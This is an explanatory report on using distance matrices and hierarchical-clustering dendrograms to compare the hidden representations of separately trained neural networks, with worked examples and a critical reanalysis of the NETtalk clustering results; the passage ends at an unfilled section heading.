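# Comparing the internal representations of independently trained networks with hierarchical clustering and dendrograms

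## Why separately trained networks are compared by their responses to shared stimuli

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a string of letters, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple processing units. Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting points often perform equally well even though the numbers inside them differ. Researchers can compare such networks using hierarchical clustering, a statistical method for sorting items into nested groups. They show both networks the same inputs, measure how similarly each network responds to the two inputs in every pair, and draw the result for each network as a tree, or dendrogram. They can then compare the trees even when they cannot directly compare the networks' individual numbers.

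The practice goes back to NETtalk, a network trained to convert written English into speech sounds and described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987). Later researchers took the same kind of measurements but compared them with numerical scores instead of by eye.

### Hidden layers, activation vectors and seeds

A network's input layer holds the stimulus, meaning one input or one class of inputs, its output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common function today is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

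Training adjusts the weights in small steps to move the output closer to the correct answer. The training data specify the correct output but not what the hidden units should do to produce it. Two networks with the same behaviour can therefore differ in their hidden layers.

A layer's activation vector is the list of all its units' activations for one stimulus, so a layer of 80 units gives 80 numbers. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the same idea spatially for populations of neurons, with each neuron as one dimension of a space and each pattern of activity as a point in it. Stimuli that produce similar patterns lie close together.

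The seed is the random choice of starting weights and training order that distinguishes otherwise identical training runs. Starting weights are random because two hidden units that began with identical incoming and outgoing weights would respond identically to every stimulus, receive the same correction at every step and remain copies of each other. Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew their starting weights uniformly from the range −0.3 to 0.3 to differentiate the hidden units. But this randomness also means that chance helps decide which unit learns which part of the task.

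Changing the random seed need not affect a network's performance much. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test images correctly. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the four networks reached that level by similar means.

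### Why weights and single units are poor objects of comparison

The obvious approach is to compare the weights directly. A very small network shows why this fails. Suppose that it has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with no biases:

- Unit 1 has incoming weights (3, 0) and outgoing weight 2.
- Unit 2 has incoming weights (0, 4) and outgoing weight −1.

For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 3 and 4, and the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Swapping the two units along with their weights gives unit 1 incoming weights (0, 4) and outgoing weight −1, and unit 2 incoming weights (3, 0) and outgoing weight 2. The hidden activations for (1, 1) become 4 and 3, but the output is still −1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 2. The output also stays the same for every other input, because it adds the same two contributions in a different order.

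Comparing the weights directly would make the two networks look like near opposites, although they compute exactly the same function. Listed unit by unit, the incoming weights are (3, 0, 0, 4) before the swap and (0, 4, 3, 0) after it, and the correlation between the two lists is −0.96.

The argument carries over to layers of any size. A hidden layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the matrix of incoming weights, b the biases and σ the nonlinear function. Its units can be reordered with a permutation matrix P, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the entries of a list. As *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) sets out, the reordered network replaces W and b with PW and Pb, and shuffles the columns of the next layer's weight matrix, V, to match, giving VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each unit separately, the layer's new activations are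 Ph, the old ones reordered. The next layer then receives VPᵀPh, which equals the original Vh because PᵀP leaves every list unchanged.

A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a layer of 80 has about 7 × 10¹¹⁸. Training doesn't favour any particular ordering, so two networks trained from different seeds will almost certainly order their units differently.

Separately trained networks differ in more than the order of their units, so reordering the units of one is not enough to match it to the other. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained many versions of NETtalk and concluded that many different sets of weights perform about equally well. They could work out what some hidden units did but could not find units in different networks that had the same function. Li and colleagues had more success with image networks, where some units had a near-perfect counterpart in another network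 and others had none.

Pairing units one-to-one is impossible when the layers differ in width. For example, the activation vectors of a three-unit layer and a ten-unit layer have different lengths, so they cannot be subtracted from each other or correlated.

### Comparing relations among stimuli

Separately trained networks share no units, but a researcher can give them the same stimuli and compare their responses without working out which unit corresponds to which. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) label each activation pattern with the stimulus that produced it, then compare the distances between patterns in one network with those in the other. Two networks can represent "red" with different patterns and still count as similar if "red" lies near "purple" and far from "green" in both.

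Paul Churchland proposed that an activation pattern's position among other patterns captures its meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two spaces of activation patterns could count as the same only if their dimensions had the same meanings, and that settling this would bring back the problem of sameness of meaning that the proposal was supposed to solve. Laakso and Cottrell replied that a pattern's meaning does depend on its relations to other patterns, but that one need not match the dimensions first. They argued that if the distances between points are the same in both spaces, neither the number of dimensions nor their interpretation matters. One can use their method of comparing distances without accepting this theory of meaning.

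The researcher chooses a set of stimuli, shows each one to both networks, and records the activation vectors of a hidden layer. She then computes the distance between the vectors for every pair of stimuli, separately for each network. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors at each unit. The results fill a distance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Kievit liken it to a look-up table for pairs of stimuli.

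For m stimuli, the matrix holds m(m − 1)/2 distances, or 4,950 for a hundred stimuli. This number doesn't depend on the width of the layer, so a network with three hidden units and one with three thousand produce matrices of the same size, with matching rows and columns. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe their key insight as first measuring the similarity between examples within each network, then comparing the two structures. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a distance matrix also allows direct comparison between animals, or between a brain area and a layer of a model, because it abstracts from the roles of individual neurons.

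This comparison is limited because a distance matrix covers only the stimuli used to compute it. Two networks can match closely on a hundred stimuli and still differ on the next one.

### What distances leave out

The two-unit network shows which changes do not affect the distances. Stimuli A, B and C are the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their activation vectors are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), the corners of a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The table shows the same three stimuli after several changes to the layer.

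| Hidden layer | A | B | C | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Units swapped | (0, 3) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Shifted by (5, 1) | (8, 1) | (5, 5) | (8, 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rotated by about 53° | (1.8, 2.4) | (−3.2, 2.4) | (−1.4, 4.8) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Unit 1 split in two | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | (1.8, 2.4, 4) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
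| Unit 1 doubled | (6, 0) | (0, 4) | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 4 | 6 |

Swapping the units reflects the triangle, shifting moves it across the plane, and rotating turns it, but none of these changes the length of a side. (A ReLU unit cannot produce the negative values in the rotated row, but a further shift would remove them without changing the distances.) In the split layer, two units with incoming weights (1.8, 0) and (2.4, 0) replace the old unit 1. With outgoing weights of 1.2 and 1.6, they reproduce its contribution exactly, so the three-unit network computes the same function as the two-unit one. It also has the same distance matrix.

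A measure is invariant to a change that doesn't affect its value. Distances are invariant to shifts and to orthogonal transformations, which are rotations, reflections and combinations of the two. Reordering the units is one kind of orthogonal transformation.

Rotation hides a resemblance more thoroughly than reordering does. After the rotation in the table, each coordinate is a mixture of both original units, so a search for matching units would find none even though the triangle is intact. There is some evidence that real networks differ in this way. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that orthogonal transformations brought separately trained image networks into good alignment, and concludes that their geometry is the same. Good alignment does not show that the geometries are identical, but it does suggest that much of the apparent difference between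 such networks is a rotation of their activation spaces. Kornblith and colleagues give a reason to expect this. When the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as the usual bell curve, applying a fixed rotation to a layer's input activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs.

The last row of the table shows the effect of rescaling a unit. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes this symmetry alongside reordering. In this row, unit 1 has incoming weights (6, 0) and outgoing weight 1. Every output stays the same, but two of the three distances change, and the closest pair is now A and C instead of B and C.

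A measure that also ignored the stretching of individual directions would discard too much information. Stretching, turning and shifting can change any triangle into any other, so a measure invariant to all of these would treat all arrangements of three stimuli as the same, unless the three lie in a line. Kornblith and colleagues add the empirical argument that networks trained from different random starts have similar directions of greatest variation, and therefore similar Euclidean distances, which depend mostly on those directions. On this view, training reproduces the scale of a direction, so a measure should keep it.

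### From distances to trees

A dendrogram shows a distance matrix as a tree, which is easier to read than the matrix when there are a hundred stimuli. Each stimulus is a leaf, the closest stimuli join first, and the height of each join is the distance at which two groups merge. In the original two-unit network, B and C join at height 3. A joins them at a height between 4 and 5, depending on the linkage rule, which defines the distance between groups.

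Two networks shown the same stimuli thus yield two trees with the same leaves. The rest of this report is about what a researcher learns when the two trees agree. The answer is not obvious, partly because researchers have not settled what it means for two neural systems to be alike. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter, still lists this among the field's open questions.

Agreement between trees also doesn't imply agreement in function, or vice versa. Doubling unit 1 in the small network changes its tree, since A and C now join first, but leaves its outputs unchanged. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, which means answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They compared tables of inner products between activation vectors, which are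 closely related to distance matrices. By adding, duplicating and rescaling units, they could give networks that compute exactly the same function nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks that compute different functions highly correlated ones.

These are constructed cases, and ordinary training may seldom produce anything so extreme. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ambiguity disappears if we consider only the networks that compute a given function with the smallest overall weights. Many networks can compute the same function, so how much we can infer from a matching pair of trees depends on which of them training tends to produce.

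## Building a dendrogram from hidden-layer activations

A dendrogram depends on choices the researcher makes before merging begins, and two networks' trees are comparable only if those choices are the same for both. Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989) illustrate the whole procedure in *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*. They rebuilt the NETtalk architecture and trained it on transcripts of English and Spanish speech. They then froze the weights, passed each training pattern through the network and saved the activations of its 80 hidden units. Next, they averaged the activation vectors for patterns with the same central letter and output phoneme (a speech sound), computed the distance between every two averages, and repeatedly merged the closest pair.

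### Stimuli, averages and layers

The stimuli determine which groups can appear. A tree built from ten animals and ten vehicles may well divide into animals and vehicles, but it can't show whether the network separates either from plants. The labels on the leaves must also match across networks. Tenorio and colleagues labelled each average partly by the phoneme the network produced, so the leaves changed as the network learned. During Spanish training, the number of letter–phoneme pairs fell from 109 to 53. Labelling by the correct answer instead gives every network the same leaves.

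Averaging over the examples of each class turns thousands of patterns into a readable tree and cancels much of the variation within the class, but it also hides anything that depends on context. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network to predict the next letter in strings generated by a small set of rules. At each step, the network received the current letter and its own previous hidden pattern. Cluster analysis showed that the hidden patterns carried information about the whole path through the string, which averaging all the patterns for a given letter would have erased.

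If the classes have different numbers of examples, averaging also distorts the tree. Suppose the examples of a class scatter around its true mean μ with total variance V, summed over units, and the researcher averages n of them. The expected squared distance between two class averages is then

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂.

The last two terms are noise, and they are largest for classes with few examples, so those classes appear too far from everything else and join the tree too late.

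In *Effects of Small Sample Sizes on the Symmetry and Reliability of Dendrograms*, Strauss, Bradley and Owen (2002) describe a tree of 32 local samples of a Mexican mouse in which samples of one to six animals tended to attach to the outside one at a time. The same pattern appeared when they simulated ten samples from a single distribution, where no real groups existed. In further simulations, they compared each tree with the one the true means would have given. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 with five measurements per animal to 0.39 with thirty.

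A hidden layer usually has far more than thirty units, although correlations among them reduce the number of independent measurements. Using the same number of examples for each class removes the systematic push to the outside of the dendrogram but not the noise. With 25 measurements and equal samples of about 13, Strauss and colleagues still expected an agreement of only about 0.75.

The choice of layer depends on the question. As *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) explains, early layers often respond to features that several classes share, while deeper layers group inputs by class. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) traces this change through one image-recognition network, in which animals and artefacts had separated by layer 97. By layer 148, many single classes, such as piggy banks and beer bottles,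 had formed their own clusters, and from layer 152 there was roughly one cluster per class. A tree from a layer so close to the output will largely reflect the labels, which any accurate network must reproduce. An intermediate layer is more informative about how the network arrives at those labels.

### Scaling the units and choosing a distance

Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over units, so each unit's average contribution is proportional to its variance across the stimuli. If one unit in an 80-unit layer has ten times the standard deviation of the others, it supplies 100/179, or 56%, of the average squared distance. The top division of the tree may then mostly separate the stimuli that activate this unit strongly from the rest. Rebuilding the tree without the unit is a quick way to check for this. The risk is greater with ReLU units, whose activations have no upper limit, than with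 NETtalk's units, whose activations stay between 0 and 1.

One remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean over the stimuli and dividing by its standard deviation. Stimuli A, B and C from the two-unit network illustrate a drawback of doing this.

| Hidden layer | Raw distances A–B, A–C, B–C | Standardised distances A–B, A–C, B–C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 4, 3 | 3.00, 2.12, 2.12 |
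| Unit 1 doubled | 7.2, 4, 6 | 3.00, 2.12, 2.12 |
| Rotated by about 53° | 5, 4, 3 | 2.42, 2.63, 2.29 |

Standardising each unit's activations cancels the effect of doubling a unit's scale, but it makes the distances sensitive to rotation. It also gives a unit that barely responds to anything as much influence as the most active one. Since separately trained networks seem to differ largely by rotations, raw activations are the better default, with standardised ones as a check.

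Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of the activation vectors. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores length. It suits cases where one stimulus activates the same units as another, only more strongly, as a brighter version of the same picture might. But angles depend on the position of the origin, so the shift by (5, 1), which left the Euclidean distances among A, B and C unchanged, lowers the cosine distance between A and B from 1 to 0.21.

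Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors. It equals the cosine distance between the vectors after each vector's average over the units is subtracted from it. Adding the same amount to every unit's activation therefore doesn't change the distance. Unlike the other two distances, it can change when the activation space rotates, because a rotation can change each vector's average.

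### Merging groups

Fernández and Gómez (2008), in *Solving Non-uniqueness in Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering Using Multidendrograms*, set out the merging procedure in steps:

1. Put each stimulus in a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them.
3. Merge them, and record that distance as the merge height.
4. Compute the distance from the new group to each of the others.
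5. Return to step 2 unless only one group remains.

Building a tree of m stimuli takes m − 1 merges. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, call the procedure greedy because it joins the closest pair at each step and never reverses a merge. A poor early merge therefore stays in the tree.

Step 4 needs a linkage rule. For two groups P and Q, the four common rules define the distance as follows:

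- **Single linkage:** the smallest distance between a member of P and a member of Q.
- **Complete linkage:** the largest such distance.
- **Average linkage:** the mean of all such distances.
- **Ward linkage:** the increase in the sum of squared distances to group centres that the merge would cause. It equals |P||Q|/(|P| + |Q|) × ‖p − q‖², where |P| and |Q| are the numbers of members and p and q are the centres.

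A single formula covers all four. According to *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026), Lance and Williams were the first to systematise the algorithms in this way, in 1966 and 1967. After groups i and j merge, the distance from the new group to any other group k is

d(i∪j, k) = αᵢ d(i, k) + αⱼ d(j, k) + β d(i, j) + γ |d(i, k) − d(j, k)|.

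The coefficients depend on the linkage. In the table, nᵢ, nⱼ and nₖ are the numbers of stimuli in groups i, j and k, and N is their sum.

| Linkage | αᵢ | αⱼ | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Complete | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | nᵢ/(nᵢ + nⱼ) | nⱼ/(nᵢ + nⱼ) | 0 | 0 |
| Ward (on squared distances) | (nᵢ + nₖ)/N | (nⱼ + nₖ)/N | −nₖ/N | 0 |

The formula uses only distances already in the distance matrix, so the program can discard the activation vectors once it has computed that matrix. The term with γ turns an average into a minimum or a maximum, because subtracting half the absolute difference of two numbers from half their sum gives the smaller number, and adding it gives the larger.

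### Four points on a line

Suppose that a layer has one unit and that four stimuli w, x, y and z give it the activations 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3. The six distances are:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| x | | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| y | | | 1.2 |

Every linkage merges w and x first, at height 1. The distance from y is 2.1 to w and 1.1 to x, so its distance to the new group is 1.1 under single linkage, 2.1 under complete linkage and 1.6 under average linkage. The distance from y to z is 1.2, so y joins w and x under single linkage but joins z under complete and average linkage.

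| Linkage | Tree | Merge heights |
|---|---|---|
| Single | (((w,x),y),z) | 1, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Complete | ((w,x),(y,z)) | 1, 1.2, 3.3 |
| Average | ((w,x),(y,z)) | 1, 1.2, 2.2 |
| Ward (square roots) | ((w,x),(y,z)) | 1, 1.2, 3.11 |

For the same four activations, single linkage separates z from the other three stimuli at the top level, while the other rules split the stimuli into two pairs. Using single linkage for one network and complete linkage for another could therefore produce different trees even if the networks were identical.

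Single linkage can find long, continuous groups, and Fernández and Gómez note that it is the only common rule whose result never depends on how the program breaks ties. However, it is prone to chaining, in which a few intermediate stimuli link two otherwise distant groups. Complete linkage produces compact groups and makes merge heights easy to interpret, because no two members of a group are farther apart than the height at which it formed. But one unusual member can keep a group from merging. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage for NETtalk.

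Average linkage depends less on any single pair of items than single or complete linkage does. *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) says it is often considered one of the best rules in practice. The paper also notes that single, complete and average linkage work with any distance, whereas Ward linkage is closely tied to Euclidean distance. Murtagh and Contreras observe that Ward linkage gives more balanced trees. Balanced trees are easier to read, but the balance may come from the linkage rule rather than the network.

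Researchers can use Ward linkage to compare vectors by direction if they first scale each one to length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is twice their cosine distance. *HCL-FF* (2026) does this with the weights that a trained classifier assigns to each class. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) instead applies single linkage to a speaker-recognition network. Because papers use different methods, their trees may differ for reasons unrelated to the networks.

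Naming the clustering rule may not be enough to reproduce a tree. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two functions in the statistics program R that offer "Ward" clustering gave different results for the same distance matrix. One needed squared distances as input, and giving it ordinary distances could produce a very different tree.

### Cophenetic distance and the fit of a tree

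The cophenetic distance between two stimuli is the height of the merge that first puts them in the same group. In the complete-linkage tree above, it is 1 for w and x, 1.2 for y and z, and 3.3 for each of the other four pairs.

For any three stimuli, the two largest cophenetic distances are equal, because two of the stimuli join first and the third then joins both of them at the same height. Mathematicians call distances with this property ultrametric. Ordinary distances seldom have it, so a tree must usually distort them. For example, the distances among w, x and y are 1, 1.1 and 2.1. A tree of a hundred stimuli also has only 99 merge heights to represent 4,950 distances.

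The cophenetic correlation measures how well the tree preserves the distances. If d is the original distance for a pair of stimuli, t is the cophenetic distance, and d̄ and t̄ are their means over all pairs, then

c = Σ(d − d̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²],

where each sum runs over all pairs. The idea goes back to Sokal and Rohlf in 1962. As Cardona, Mir and colleagues (2013), in *Cophenetic metrics for phylogenetic trees, after Sokal and Rohlf*, recount, they proposed comparing two trees through their tables of cophenetic values. Here the comparison is between one tree and the distances that produced it.

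For the four points on a line, the cophenetic correlation is about 0.58 with single linkage and 0.63 with complete linkage. Single linkage maps distances between 1 and 3.3 to heights between 1 and 1.2. Complete linkage gives x and y, which are 1.1 apart, the same cophenetic distance as w and z, which are 3.3 apart. PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation*, a manual page for statistics software, includes an example with a correlation of 0.958.

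The low values are a reason to be cautious about these trees. The four points are almost evenly spaced and have no natural groups, but both rules still returned a complete tree, as hierarchical clustering always does. Strauss and colleagues regard this as a major weakness of the method, because it is usually difficult to assess whether the resulting groups are statistically significant. Greenacre's *A simple permutation test for clusteredness* describes a test of whether a tree shows more clustering than chance would produce and, if so, at what level to cut it into groups. A simple version for activations would repeatedly shuffle each unit's values across the stimuli and rebuild the tree, then compare the real merge heights with those from the shuffled data.

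A dendrogram can have a high cophenetic correlation and still contain unreliable branches. If the stimuli form two distant groups, the gap between them dominates the correlation, and the branches within each group could be arbitrary.

### Reading the tree without being misled

Chaining looks like a staircase, with stimuli joining one large group one after another, as in the single-linkage tree of w, x, y and z. Unequal numbers of examples can also produce a staircase, as in the mouse data, so the remedy depends on the cause. If the staircase disappears under average linkage, the linkage rule was probably responsible. If the classes that join last are those with the fewest examples, the cause is probably the class averages.

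When distances are tied, average linkage can produce different trees from the same data. Fernández and Gómez give an example of four points in a row, with distances of 2, 2 and 3 between neighbors. Average linkage can start with either pair at distance 2, and one of these choices leads to a second tie, so three different trees are possible. In one of them, the third point joins the fourth before the second, although it is closer to the second. To avoid this, they merge all tied groups at once and draw the merge as a band covering the range of distances involved.

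Exact ties are rare among measured activations, but small differences can have the same effect. If x moves from 1 to 1.1, it becomes closer to y than to w, and complete linkage gives (((x,y),w),z) instead of two pairs. The cophenetic distance between x and y drops from 3.3 to 1 under complete linkage, but only from 1.1 to 1 under single linkage. Two networks with nearly identical distances can therefore have quite different trees, especially under complete linkage.

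The order of the leaves can also mislead. The two branches at any join can swap places without changing the tree, so a binary tree with n leaves can be drawn in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. Neighbouring leaves may therefore belong to groups that join only at the top. Other features of the drawing may also be meaningless. Tenorio and colleagues (1990) explain that the vertical lines in their plots show distances, but the lengths of the horizontal lines have no significance. They use the same relative distance scale in every plot so that readers can compare heights between plots.

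Showing the distances beside the tree helps readers check the tree. *HOLE* (2025) pairs each dendrogram with a coloured table of the distance matrix, reordered so that similar items lie next to each other. A genuine group appears as a block of small distances along the diagonal. When the tree separates two stimuli that are close, as complete linkage does with x and y, readers can see this in the table.

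### Checking which branches are stable

Resampling shows which branches would still appear if the measurements were slightly different. If each leaf is a class average, the researcher randomly draws a new set of examples for each class with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. She recomputes the averages and the tree, then repeats the whole process perhaps a thousand times. The support for a branch is the share of trees in which exactly the same stimuli form a group. Strauss and colleagues argue that this method, called the bootstrap, should be standard practice for dendrograms.

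Suppose x in the four-point example is an average with a standard error of 0.1 and the other three values are exact. Complete linkage forms the pair {w, x} only when x falls below 1.05. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens in about 69% of the resampled trees, and x joins y first in the other 31%. The original dendrogram does not show this uncertainty about its main division.

Resampling the stimuli tests whether a branch depends on the particular set chosen. Leaving some stimuli out is better than drawing with replacement, because two copies of one stimulus would always merge at height zero. In the example, removing x leaves y and z together under complete linkage. Under single linkage, y joined w before it joined z only because x bridged y and w. Without x, y joins z first.

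A researcher comparing two networks needs to run these checks on each network separately. A branch with 69% support in both networks would often appear in only one of their trees even if the underlying distances were identical, so its absence from one tree is weak evidence that the networks differ.

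## The NETtalk experiment: three networks and one hierarchy

Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the trees of three NETtalk networks that started from different random weights. They covered the comparison in two sentences and reported none of the stability checks described above. Those sentences contain the central claim of this line of work, that networks with unrelated weights can organise the same stimuli in the same way.

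### From letters to phonemes

NETtalk's task is to give the phoneme for the middle letter in a seven-letter window of text. The other six letters provide context, which matters because the same letter can stand for different sounds in English, as "a" does in "gave" and "have". Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one is on at a time. The 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. The network has 18,629 weights: 16,240 from input to hidden units, 2,080 from hidden to output units, and a threshold for each of the 309 units.

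Of the 26 output units, 21 represent articulatory features (such as tongue position and voicing) and a few punctuation features. The other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. Each phoneme is a combination of features, and the network's answer is the phoneme whose combination makes the smallest angle with the output vector.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary until it got 95% of the phonemes right. A network with no hidden layer levelled off at 82%, so direct connections from letters to features are enough for much of the task.

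About 16 of the 80 hidden units (20%) were highly active for any given letter in its context. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities.

### The tree of 79 correspondences

Each leaf of the tree is a letter paired with a sound. The letter "c" has one leaf for its sound in "cat" and another for its sound in "city". Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each pair over the training words, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They then clustered the vectors by Euclidean distance with complete linkage.

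The top division completely separated vowels from consonants. Below that, vowels grouped mainly by letter, so the various sounds of "a" tended to fall together. Consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on how similar they sounded.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the clustering for three networks with different random starts. They report that the patterns of weights were "completely different" but that the trees showed "the same hierarchies, with some differences in the details". They print only one of the trees, and they give no score for the agreement, no estimate of the agreement expected by chance, and no account of the differences.

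### How far three networks support the conclusion

Chance cannot plausibly explain why all three networks separate vowels from consonants at the top division, because there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to divide 79 leaves into two groups. Agreement on the lower branches is harder to judge. A tree with 79 leaves has 78 merges, and "some differences in the details" could mean that the three trees differ in five of them or in forty.

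Three networks is also a small sample. If half of all training runs produced some other arrangement of the vowels, three runs would still all produce this one an eighth of the time. The paper describes networks with 120 hidden units, with two hidden layers, and with windows of three to eleven letters, but it reports the clustering only for the standard design. The result therefore applies to different random starts but not to different architectures.

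The contrast with the weights is less striking than it sounds, because two copies of one network with their hidden units in a different order would also have very different weights, as the two-unit example showed. Even a single network can perform about equally well with different weights. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight in a trained network, whose weights had an average magnitude of 0.8, performance hardly changed. Their failure to find units with the same function in different networks is better evidence that the networks really differed.

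From these results they concluded that a network's invariant properties lie in functional groups of units, not in single units or connections. They suggested that the same might hold for the brain, and that a detailed wiring diagram of the cerebral cortex might reveal little about its function. In the paper's abstract they propose groups larger than a few cells but smaller than the whole population.

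The trees support only part of this. They show that a coarse description of the layer can stay the same when the weights change, but not that the description belongs to groups of intermediate size, because every distance in the tree is a sum over all 80 units. The tree would look the same whether 16 units carried the distinction between vowels and consonants or all 80 carried a little of it. A more direct test would be to cluster random subsets of units and find how small a subset still gives the same tree.

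### What the three networks had in common

The networks differed only in their random starting weights. They shared the training words, the input code and the target outputs, and any of these could have produced the same groups in all three trees.

The input code favours grouping by letter. Whenever "a" is in the middle of the window, the same input unit is on and makes the same contribution to each hidden unit, whatever sound the "a" has. This may partly explain why vowels grouped by letter. The code for the middle letter can't explain the top division, though, because the codes for any two different letters are equally far apart, so "a" is no closer to "e" than to "t". The surrounding letters could contribute to that division, since vowels and consonants tend to have different neighbours.

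Using the same words also gave the networks the same sampling errors. A correspondence that occurs in only a few words could therefore end up on the outside of all three trees, as small samples did in the mouse data, and it would look as if the networks had learned the same thing about English spelling.

The target outputs are the strongest candidate. Four sounds illustrate how Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded them:

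| Sound | Position in mouth | Type | Vowel height |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p" in "pet" | front 1 | stop | – |
| "b" in "bet" | front 1 | stop, voiced | – |
| "i" in "bit" | front 1 | – | high |
| first "e" in "Pete" | front 1 | tensed | high |

The codes for "p" and "b" differ in one unit, as do the codes for the two vowels, while the codes for "b" and the vowel of "Pete" differ in four. The same pattern holds for almost the whole list. Except for two unusual symbols, for sounds in "one" and "logic", every vowel turns on at least one of the three height units, and every consonant turns on a unit for a manner of articulation, such as stop or nasal.

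The stress units further separate vowels from consonants. Vowels have a stress level, while other letters have an arrow pointing towards the stressed vowel, and the levels and arrows use different output units. Including the stress units, the targets for a vowel and a consonant differ in at least four units.

An output unit adds up weighted hidden activations, so it can be on for one set of patterns and off for another only if a flat boundary separates the two sets in the hidden space. Training therefore pushed every network to place vowels and consonants on different sides of several boundaries. This makes a top division into vowels and consonants unsurprising, though the two groups need not be far apart, because large outgoing weights can amplify a small gap. The course of learning fits this explanation. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk on a child's speech, at first it produced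 the same vowel for all vowels and the same consonant for all consonants.

Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, argued that the designers had put the distinction into the network themselves. He counted how often each articulatory feature appeared in the codes for vowels and for consonants, and found that only 8 of 24 features appeared in both. "Tensed", for example, appeared in nine vowels and no consonants.

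His count overstates the separation. He treats "labial" and "front 1" as separate features, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg's appendix lists them as two names for one output unit, and vowels and consonants share the other five mouth-position units too. The height, manner and stress units still separate vowels from consonants, so Verschure's explanation remains possible. Whether it is necessary depends on what happens when the target code has no such groups of units.

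### Rosenberg's network without articulatory features

Rosenberg (1987) had already reported that experiment in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*. The network kept the seven-letter window and the 80 hidden units, but its output code left out stress and gave each phoneme or special symbol its own unit, 55 in all. Any two targets therefore differ in exactly two units, so the code makes no pair of phonemes more alike than any other.

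Rosenberg trained the network on 16,000 dictionary words, going through them ten times. It then got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the whole words right in a set of 1,000 new words. He used the new words to compute an average hidden pattern for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out cases the network got wrong. He clustered the averages by correlation distance with average linkage, and reports that complete linkage gave similar results.

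Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with two exceptions. The articulatory target code is therefore not needed to produce this division, although it may have strengthened the division in the original networks.

The arrangement within the branches did change. Vowels now divided first by place of articulation and then by tongue height. Front vowels, such as those in "Pete" and "bet", were on one side, and back vowels, such as those in "lute" and "boat", were on the other. Consonants grouped by the letters that usually spell them. One group held the first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", all of which can be spelled with "t".

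This is nearly the reverse of the first tree, in which consonants grouped more by sound. The target code is a likely reason. In the original code, the first sounds of "test" and "thin" differ in four articulatory units, while "t" and "d" differ in one, so training would tend to bring "t" closer to "d". The neutral code removes that pressure, and the consonants group mainly by spelling. Rosenberg also changed the leaves, the training words, the distance measure and the linkage method, so the target code may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the three original networks shared consonant branches partly because they were trained on the same targets.

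### Finding the vowel map in the spelling

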